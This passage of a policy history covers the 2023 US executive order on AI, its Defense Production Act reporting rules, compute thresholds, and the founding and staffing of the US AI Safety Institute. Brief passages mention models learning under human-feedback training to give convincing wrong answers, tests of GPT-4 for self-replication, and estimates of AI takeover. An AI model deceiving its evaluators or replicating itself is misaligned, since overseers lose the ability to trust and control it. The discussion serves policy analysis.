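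The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) outlines the three active parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, Title III provides loans and subsidies for production, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. The order does not name the provision it relies on. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the order relied mainly on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

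Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the reporting requirement was legal. They argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis finds both arguments legally dubious. The first is particularly weak against section 4.2, which only requires companies to answer questions. But the analysis acknowledges that the order was unusual. Earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment, while this requirement was "ongoing". In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on American business owners and workers.

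*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, made a more careful case. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure supplies for national defense. Mehra argued that the order served other ends, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI content, and that the information it gathered would be more useful for writing future regulations than for producing anything. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

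Part of Mehra's argument rests on the wrong passages. Mehra takes the order's aims on discrimination and labeling from its opening sections, which apply to the whole 36-page order. Section 4.2 states its own purpose, which is to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra's point about future regulation is harder to dismiss, because at Bletchley Raimondo presented the reports as a step toward safe AI and did not mention defense supplies.

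When the Commerce Department later drafted a permanent rule, it supplied the missing argument. It reasoned that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need to build in the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or manipulate them. This is a plausible reason to ask about security and reliability, but its connection to whether a model can copy itself is less direct.

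Nobody had challenged section 4.2 in court by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later. The dispute over the Act resumed in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Hegseth probably had the far more coercive Title I in mind. It also points out that Republicans had called Biden's much milder use of the Act overreach, and that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all.

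### Counting operations

The reporting requirement began before training, when a developer cannot know whether a model will be dangerous, so the order needed a test that a company could apply in advance. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and provided interim conditions to use until the department set its own.

A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication). For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

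A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold therefore works out as:

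parameters ≈ 10^26 ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 1.1 trillion

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would use about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, which Morrison Foerster calculated was about 1/318 of the threshold. According to a Time report that the firm cited, an administration official said at a briefing that the threshold would not cover any current model but would probably cover the next generation of leading models.

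For a biological model with 10 billion parameters, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.7 trillion tokens. A lower threshold for such models makes sense if a small, specialized system could help someone design a pathogen. But the definition of a dual-use foundation model requires broad training data and usefulness in many contexts, so a company whose only large model was a protein model could have argued that it had nothing to report.

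To meet the interim test, a computing cluster had to be in a single data center, have a network that carried more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. In practice, clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same training would take 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes.

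Such a cluster was enormous for 2023. At the speed Morrison Foerster used for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, it would need about 50,000 chips. That speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications. Without sparsity, the chip is about half as fast, and the cluster would need about 100,000.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had proposed the general threshold of 10^26 operations to Congress in June (RAND reportedly helped draft the order). But his threshold for clusters was 1,000 chips, which would need more than three years to perform that many operations at the H100's speed without sparsity. The order's cluster threshold was closer to the scale at which a company could train a reportable model quickly. It still excluded a cluster a tenth as fast as the threshold, which could perform 10^26 operations in about four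 months at full speed, although the developer would still have had to report the training run.

#### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Critics disliked using computing power to decide who should report. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, and Mehra called them "artificial". The number of operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. A developer with better methods or data can get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. A company can also deliberately keep a model just below the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, because Nvidia had already designed chips just under the export limits.

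The main argument for the threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before the run starts, when there is no model to test. The number is also much clearer than the July commitments' phrase "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Crossing the threshold only made a company answer questions, so covering a model that posed little risk did little harm. Missing a model that should have been covered was a worse problem, which the order addressed by having the Commerce Department keep the conditions up to date. The threshold was a reasonable way to choose which companies to question, though it would have been a poor way to decide which models were safe to release.

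The order applied the same compute threshold to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Commerce Department had to propose regulations that would require cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The 2023 commitments had no equivalent requirement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that this later rule also used a compute threshold, to determine which model weights needed export restrictions.

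### What became of each promise

The table compares the five commitments that have the clearest counterparts in the order, or a notable lack of one, with the matching provisions.

| 2023 commitment | Provision in the 2023 order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models | 4.1(a)(ii): NIST writes guidelines. 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report results | NIST task, plus a duty to report. No explicit duty to test |
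| 2. Share information on risks | 4.2(a)(i): developers report to the federal government | Duty toward the government. Nothing on sharing between companies |
| 3. Guard unreleased weights | 4.2(a)(i)(B): developers report who holds the weights and how they protect them. 4.1(a)(i)(B): NIST writes secure-development guidance | Duty to report, plus a NIST task. No minimum level of security |
| 5. Watermark AI sound and images | 4.5: the Commerce Department reports on methods, then writes guidance | Task for the Commerce Department, with NIST's help. No duty for companies |
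| 6. Publish reports on new models | None | Nothing |

Where the table lists a duty, it is only a duty to report to the government. A company with poor security around its model weights would have complied fully by describing that security accurately. The reporting duty is still stricter than the July promise in one way, because a company would have had to report its actual precautions in writing to a federal agency, and the Act carries criminal penalties for noncompliance.

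The order did not address the companies' promise to publish reports. Companies would tell the Commerce Department much of what they had promised to tell the public about test results, but the Defense Production Act generally forbids the government to disclose business information collected this way. People outside government still had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

On watermarks, the order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways of labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and another 180 days to turn the findings into guidance. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) listed recommendations on watermarking among NIST's new tasks. The order's definition of watermarking includes text, which the companies had left out of their commitment, but its plan for putting labels into use covered only the government's own content.

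The order also left the July dispute over open weights unresolved. Section 4.6 stated that publishing a model's weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. Meta and other companies that released their weights could continue to do so.

### The survey and the proposed rule

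The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the Commerce Department's export controls, handled the reporting. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Within days, the department announced that the reporting had begun but gave few details. According to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis, the department had published nothing more about the requirements by July.

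The order called for continuous reporting, but a survey collects information only once, so the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule on September 9. In its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule would "help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

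The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), set out a quarterly procedure. For example, a company that planned in April to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September would have to notify the bureau by April 15, because each notice covered plans for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, the security of weights, and red-teaming. The company would have 30 days to answer and, if its answers were incomplete, 14 days to correct them. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

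The bureau changed several of the order's terms:

- **Clusters:** the machines no longer had to be in a single data center, so a company could not escape by spreading them over several sites. The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau also specified that companies should calculate speed without sparsity.
- **Training runs:** the order counted all the computing used to train a model, while the proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. It did not explain whether a developer should add up separate runs, such as initial training and later fine-tuning.
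- **Biological models:** the bureau planned to cover these in a separate survey.
- **Other information:** companies would also have to answer questions about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The bureau presented this as one of the order's requirements, but section 4.2 has no such item.

The most important change was to the question about red-teaming. The proposal would have required results from "relevant AI red-team testing" but dropped the reference to NIST's guidance, so a company could have reported tests of its own design with no connection to NIST's methods. That reference might have given the voluntary guidelines some force, and without it officials were less likely to be able to compare the results.

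Mehra argued that disclosure would require investment in staff and systems and could delay products, hurting American firms in their competition with China, but Mehra gave no dollar estimate. The bureau expected the rule to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The estimate could be too low, since the bureau could ask further questions, but even several times as much work would be minor for a company able to train such a model. The proposal also did not require companies to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Security was a better-founded worry, since the answers would put every leading developer's plans and defenses in one place. The bureau itself described the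 information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could report. Without one, the government would hear about a company's models only from the company.

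The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. At the end of that month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had disclosed red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. But the bureau had written in September that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so at least some of the red-team results probably came from models that were below the threshold or still in development.

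AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November, after Trump won the presidential election. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. An order published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. No final rule appears to have followed. The quarterly reports never began, and the companies' answers to the 2024 survey remain confidential.

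## The founding of the US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to February 2024

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the US Embassy in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced it the same day to the governments and companies meeting at Bletchley Park.

### The announcement

*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) devotes one sentence to the institute, which would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Harris spent much longer on what "safety" should mean. She acknowledged that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity, then asked whether it was not also existential for a patient to lose his health plan to a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased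 facial recognition. Her definition of AI safety covered all these harms. She called the companies' commitments "an initial step" and asked for legislation, arguing that without regulation some technology companies put profit first.

Raimondo limited her summit speech to "the most advanced AI" and two kinds of danger: misuse, and systems that do not work as intended. After describing the commitments and the order, she said that standards and testing capability would also be critical, so the United States would create an institute at NIST "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". She also promised a formal partnership with the UK institute, which Britain was launching at the time.

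The fullest list of plans is in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The institute would:

- write guidelines, tools and benchmarks for finding and reducing dangerous capabilities, as a way of putting NIST's risk framework into practice;
- evaluate AI itself, including by red-teaming;
- write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy;
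- help to develop a workforce for safe AI;
- share information and research with similar institutes abroad.

The plan for the institute to run its own evaluations went beyond the order, which did not tell NIST to test any company's model. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) gave the institute the lead in the government's safety work, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", but the specific functions it listed were standards and testing environments for researchers. NIST can write a guideline with its own staff and public comments, but it needs access to a model to test it, and neither document explained how the institute would get that access.

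The guidance for regulators was potentially important too. NIST cannot make rules, but an agency that can might have copied NIST's advice into one.

### An institute without a statute

The order does not mention the institute. It assigns the tasks in section 4.1 to the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and leaves them to organize the work. It does name other new bodies, including a White House AI Council and an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the secretary of homeland security. The Commerce Department created the institute by administrative decision and presented it as a way to carry out the department's duties under the order.

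This was easy to miss because the Commerce Department's press releases described the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden". FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* wrongly described it as outlined in the order. The date of its founding is also unclear. Harris said on November 1 that she and Biden "have established" the institute, the department said the same day that it "will establish" the institute, and a department release three months later used both tenses.

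NIST relied on existing laws for its legal authority. Its invitation to outside partners cited statutes on the agency's general functions and on joint research. It also cited a provision that CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NIST to write its risk framework.

The institute therefore had only NIST's existing powers, and could not demand a model or delay a release. Even the order's compulsory reports went to another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

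The order also provided no funding. A president can assign work to an agency, but Congress has to fund it, and section 13 makes all of the order's tasks subject to the availability of appropriations.

A later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close the institute without asking Congress. But Trump's revocation of the order did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it.

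Some members of Congress tried to give the institute a firmer basis through the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, whose main provisions began with a section on an AI Safety Institute, but Congress did not pass the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that, after Trump's election, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing lawmakers to fund the institute and make it permanent. Not everyone close to the incoming administration agreed. The companies' support is less surprising given that the institute could test and advise but not regulate them.

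H.R. 8516, a House bill in the next Congress, would require the NIST director to establish the renamed body, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

### The consortium

Raimondo also announced a consortium of outside organizations to work with the institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice of November 2, explained how to join. Each organization sent a letter of interest describing its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or other capabilities it would use. NIST would select from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

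Each selected organization then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner. Organizations that could not legally sign one could join under a separate agreement at NIST's discretion.

NIST wanted expertise in red-teaming, AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do), psychometrics, economic analysis and workforce skills. Members could contribute models, data and infrastructure, or host visiting researchers and workshops. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said the agency wanted the institute to be "highly interactive" because the technology was emerging so quickly.

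The first workshop took place at the Commerce Department on November 17. The prepared remarks (NIST, 2023) describe the government's approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures", including the companies' commitments, with standards and the ability to evaluate models. They mention the order but not its reporting requirement, which was the only part that compelled companies to act.

NIST had received more than 600 letters by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Raimondo launched the consortium on February 8 with more than 200 members. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called the consortium the largest collection of test and evaluation teams so far.

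At least six of the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023 joined the consortium. The Washington Examiner's *200-plus tech companies join consortium to assist with AI Safety Institute* named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety* added Meta. Many other members used AI more than they built it. Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* (2024) listed Wells Fargo, Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic and Johns Hopkins University. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not join.

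The members' work covered nearly everything the order had asked of NIST in section 4.1, which gave them a chance to influence the guidelines while NIST was still drafting them. But the notice gave them no vote on the final text, and NIST did not guarantee that it would use their submissions. The notice also did not require companies to hand over unreleased models for testing or to follow the guidelines afterwards.

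An obvious worry was that AI companies would help write the tests for their own products. PYMNTS quoted Raimondo's answer, that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry". She had a point, since the companies had the strongest models and much of the experience of testing them. The consortium was also far more open than the talks behind the July commitments, with members including universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. But a hospital using a diagnostic tool needs different tests from a company training frontier models. With more than 200 members and subjects ranging from red-teaming to psychometrics, NIST risked spreading its small staff too thin when it had less than six months to finish the order's guidelines.

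The consortium eventually had more than 280 members. NIST gave that figure in May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new letters of interest. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes a wider scope that includes innovation, investment and security. FedScoop noted that the announcement was the first news about the consortium in some time.

### The first budget

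In January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million for the institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In March, Congress included "up to $10 million" in its spending bill for the 2024 fiscal year. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called this a strong down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding*. The four senators welcomed it as initial funding, in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

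The senators had wanted this money added to NIST's existing budget, but FedScoop reported that it was not. The words "up to" also set a maximum but no minimum. NIST would have to pay for the institute from its existing funds, and a Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee warned that this could lead to cuts in other research.

Those funds were shrinking. NIST's total budget fell nearly 12 percent to $1.46 billion, including about $300 million in earmarks, which lawmakers had assigned to outside projects. Without earmarks, its base budget was $1.16 billion, down 8 percent, according to Physics Today's *Many US science agencies see cuts in final 2024 budget*. The account that pays for research on AI and other technologies fell from $890 million to $857 million, also excluding earmarks. The Democratic staffer said Congress had never cut this account before, while a Republican Senate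 aide pointed out that it was still larger than in 2022. The full $10 million would have been only about 1.2 percent of the account.

Britain was spending much more. In 2023 its government gave an initial £100 million, roughly $125 million, to the taskforce that became the UK institute. That is about 12 times the American figure, but the comparison is rough because the British money was start-up funding and the American figure was a ceiling for one fiscal year. Still, the United States was home to most of the companies whose models both institutes wanted to test.

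NIST's buildings were in poor condition as well. On March 6, 2024, The Washington Post reported on black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and unreliable internet connections at the agency's campuses in Maryland and Colorado. It had interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others, some of them anonymously, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The budget supports their account. NIST had a huge backlog of repairs and made them a top priority in its request, but Congress cut the money for construction and repairs by a third. These problems would affect testing AI models more than writing guidelines, because testing environments would need reliable power and networks.

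The interviewees also described minimal staffing. The order had tried to make hiring easier across the government, for example by telling the federal personnel office to consider letting agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual competition. This could speed up hiring, but it didn't fund salaries. The institute had to recruit most of its staff from scratch. Fortune reported that in February 2025 most of them were still on probation, the trial period for new federal employees. That made them vulnerable when the Trump administration began planning layoffs.

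### Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi

The institute had no director for its first three months. On February 7, 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Biden had signed the order 100 days earlier, and NIST had 170 days left to complete its main tasks. Kelly said those tasks would be the institute's first priority, but she also wanted to build it into "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

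Kelly came from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy and worked on financial regulation and technology. She had a law degree from Yale and a master's in social policy from Oxford. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called her "a driving force" behind the order. The biography in the Commerce Department's longer version of the announcement credits her with the order's domestic parts, especially on competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers, and with helping to lead talks with allies on AI governance. Her experience was therefore mainly in policy and negotiation, which would be useful for an institute that needed companies to cooperate voluntarily.

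Tabassi had led the work on NIST's risk framework and been associate director for emerging technologies in its information technology laboratory. Her new job was to run the technical programs, including research, guidance and evaluations of advanced language models. She knew how NIST built agreement on a voluntary document, and the executive order now required several more such documents.

Both leaders came from inside the government, and neither was known mainly for work on catastrophic risks from AI. In April, Raimondo added Paul Christiano, whose nonprofit had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself.

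## Who was hired from the AI safety community, and the dispute over it

The argument over the safety community's influence began months before Christiano's appointment. In December 2023, when the institute had neither a director nor a budget, Politico reported that the research organization RAND had helped write Biden's executive order. That month, members of Congress asked NIST how it would choose the researchers it funded.

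### RAND and the executive order

RAND helped draft the order, but accounts differ on how much. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, recounted the Politico report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to that report, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which contains NIST's tasks and the developers' reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, making initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order.

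Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. These matches, and the one between the order's training threshold and Matheny's proposal, are weaker evidence than the drafts because White House staff could have taken the ideas from public testimony.

Critics were also suspicious of RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit. He put the October money into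 a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies, and a fund for research to inform policymakers about emerging technology. The listed purposes do not include drafting the order, though the research fund comes close to that kind of work.

Cruz also listed RAND's ties to AI companies. Matheny had been one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz concluded that RAND was close to companies that would benefit from the order. But section 4.2 put its reporting duties on those same companies and exempted smaller competitors that trained below the threshold. Cruz's other charge, that section 4 was a plan to control speech, has little basis in the text, because section 4.2 did not tell developers what their models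 could say.

RAND was one part of a larger network. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices and elsewhere in Washington, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later gave an example from inside the White House, based on government records. While Matheny worked there in 2021 and 2022, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded, under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's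 first funding round.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that ties like these do not show donors dictating policy, because donors often pick people who already agree with them. That reading of the evidence seems right to me, but a funder that picks many such people still gives one school of thought more representation among policymakers.

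The clearest fault was a lack of disclosure. People learned from reporters, after Biden had signed the order, that an outside organization had drafted parts of it.

### The House letter

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Politico reported that they criticized NIST for failing to announce a competition for the institute's planned research grants. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, they were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with RAND. But the letter does not name RAND, and most of its criticism is about the quality of AI safety research.

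The lawmakers wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes a further warning that developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years". The order had given NIST 270 days for its main tasks. The lawmakers asked for a staff briefing and wanted grant recipients to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they hoped to avoid outcomes such as invalid evaluation methods and research that companies kept secret.

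The criticism of the science was largely accurate, as ARC Evals and NIST had more or less acknowledged. But the weakness affected AI measurement in general, so NIST could not have avoided it by funding other researchers. The demand for open competition was stronger, since competition would have let outside reviewers compare RAND's methods with others.

The signatories were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024 three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request for $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the doubts in the signatories' letter in arguing that NIST should build agreement on methods that were empirically sound and protected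 people's rights.

It is unclear what became of the RAND plan. In September 2024 NIST announced a grant, under an existing program, to Carnegie Mellon University for a center on AI evaluation. The center was to support NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which was separate from the institute.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on April 16, 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend.

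At OpenAI he helped to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the answer they prefer from several that a model has written. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict how much people would like any given answer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The method helped turn text predictors into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. But it rewards whatever people approve of, so a model can learn to give convincing wrong answers when the people judging it cannot spot the error. This problem grows as models take on work that people find hard to check.

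Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advised the center's testing project, ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 from outside OpenAI. He had therefore worked with both a leading developer and outside testers, the two sides of the institute's main relationship.

His new job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for "capabilities of national security concern", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also help write guidance on these tests and on reducing the risks they revealed. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists the same duties.

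#### The 50 percent estimate

Some coverage focused on a forecast by Christiano. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him a "doomer" who had once predicted a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. It left out a condition that appears in an April 2023 social media post, reproduced in The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. The post put the chance of doom at 50 percent "once AI systems are human-level intelligent".

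The estimate is conditional on AI reaching human level, so someone who accepted it but saw only a 60 percent chance of AI ever getting there would put the overall risk from this source at 30 percent.

"Doom" is also vague. In a blog post that same month, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. The second figure includes takeover and other ways for things to go wrong. These estimates are one person's judgment, and they are still alarming, but "AI will probably kill everyone" is not a fair summary of them.

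### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, weeks before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

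VentureBeat's story does not establish that there was a revolt at NIST, though some employees may well have objected, perhaps strongly. The story relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation", and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave. The number matters because 50 would have been a crisis at an agency of about 3,400 people, while two would have been a personnel problem. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded when the story appeared. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public.

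#### Objectivity and present harms

The objection deserves consideration however many people held it, because NIST depends on its reputation for neutral measurement. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run the public red-teaming event at DEF CON, told VentureBeat in February that NIST was "sort of the adults in the room". She thought it was a good sign that the institute was there, among career employees who did not depend on whoever was in power. Christiano's position was also non-political, but a hurried, direct choice by a cabinet secretary would have looked a lot like a political appointment to his colleagues.

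Critics of effective altruism also argued that focusing on a future catastrophe drew attention away from harms people could already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures. With at most $10 million, the institute could not test for everything, and one might reasonably have expected a head of AI safety who thought AI takeover was a serious possibility to spend the money testing for it.

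Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the hire in the same story. He pointed out that the order specifically directed NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. He also wrote on X that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring. But he understood the scientists' unease about a program to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would make NIST lose its best people.

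Kaushik's praise was a little inaccurate. Christiano was a computer scientist with no evident background in chemistry or biology, and the institute would need other specialists to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen was any good. His rare skill was finding out what a model could do when testers gave it tools and help. Few people had done that with a frontier model before its release, and most of them worked for the AI companies.

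ARC Evals, whose staff were worried about catastrophe, tested GPT-4 for self-replication and got a reassuring result. This also counts against the fear that Christiano would find danger wherever he looked, but it is limited evidence about him because he only advised that work.

Christiano did not choose the institute's priorities alone. The order and Raimondo's speech at Bletchley Park had already emphasized the dangers of the most advanced models. Anyone who wanted more work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, had more reason to object to those decisions than to the person hired to carry them out.

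### The rest of the leadership

Of the institute's seven leaders in April 2024, only Christiano came from the safety community.

| Leader | Role | Main background | From the safety community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy | No |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST | No |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Yes |
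| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Defense and intelligence research agencies, University of Southern California | No |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department administration | No |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political science and ethics at Stanford | No |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House, NIST | No |

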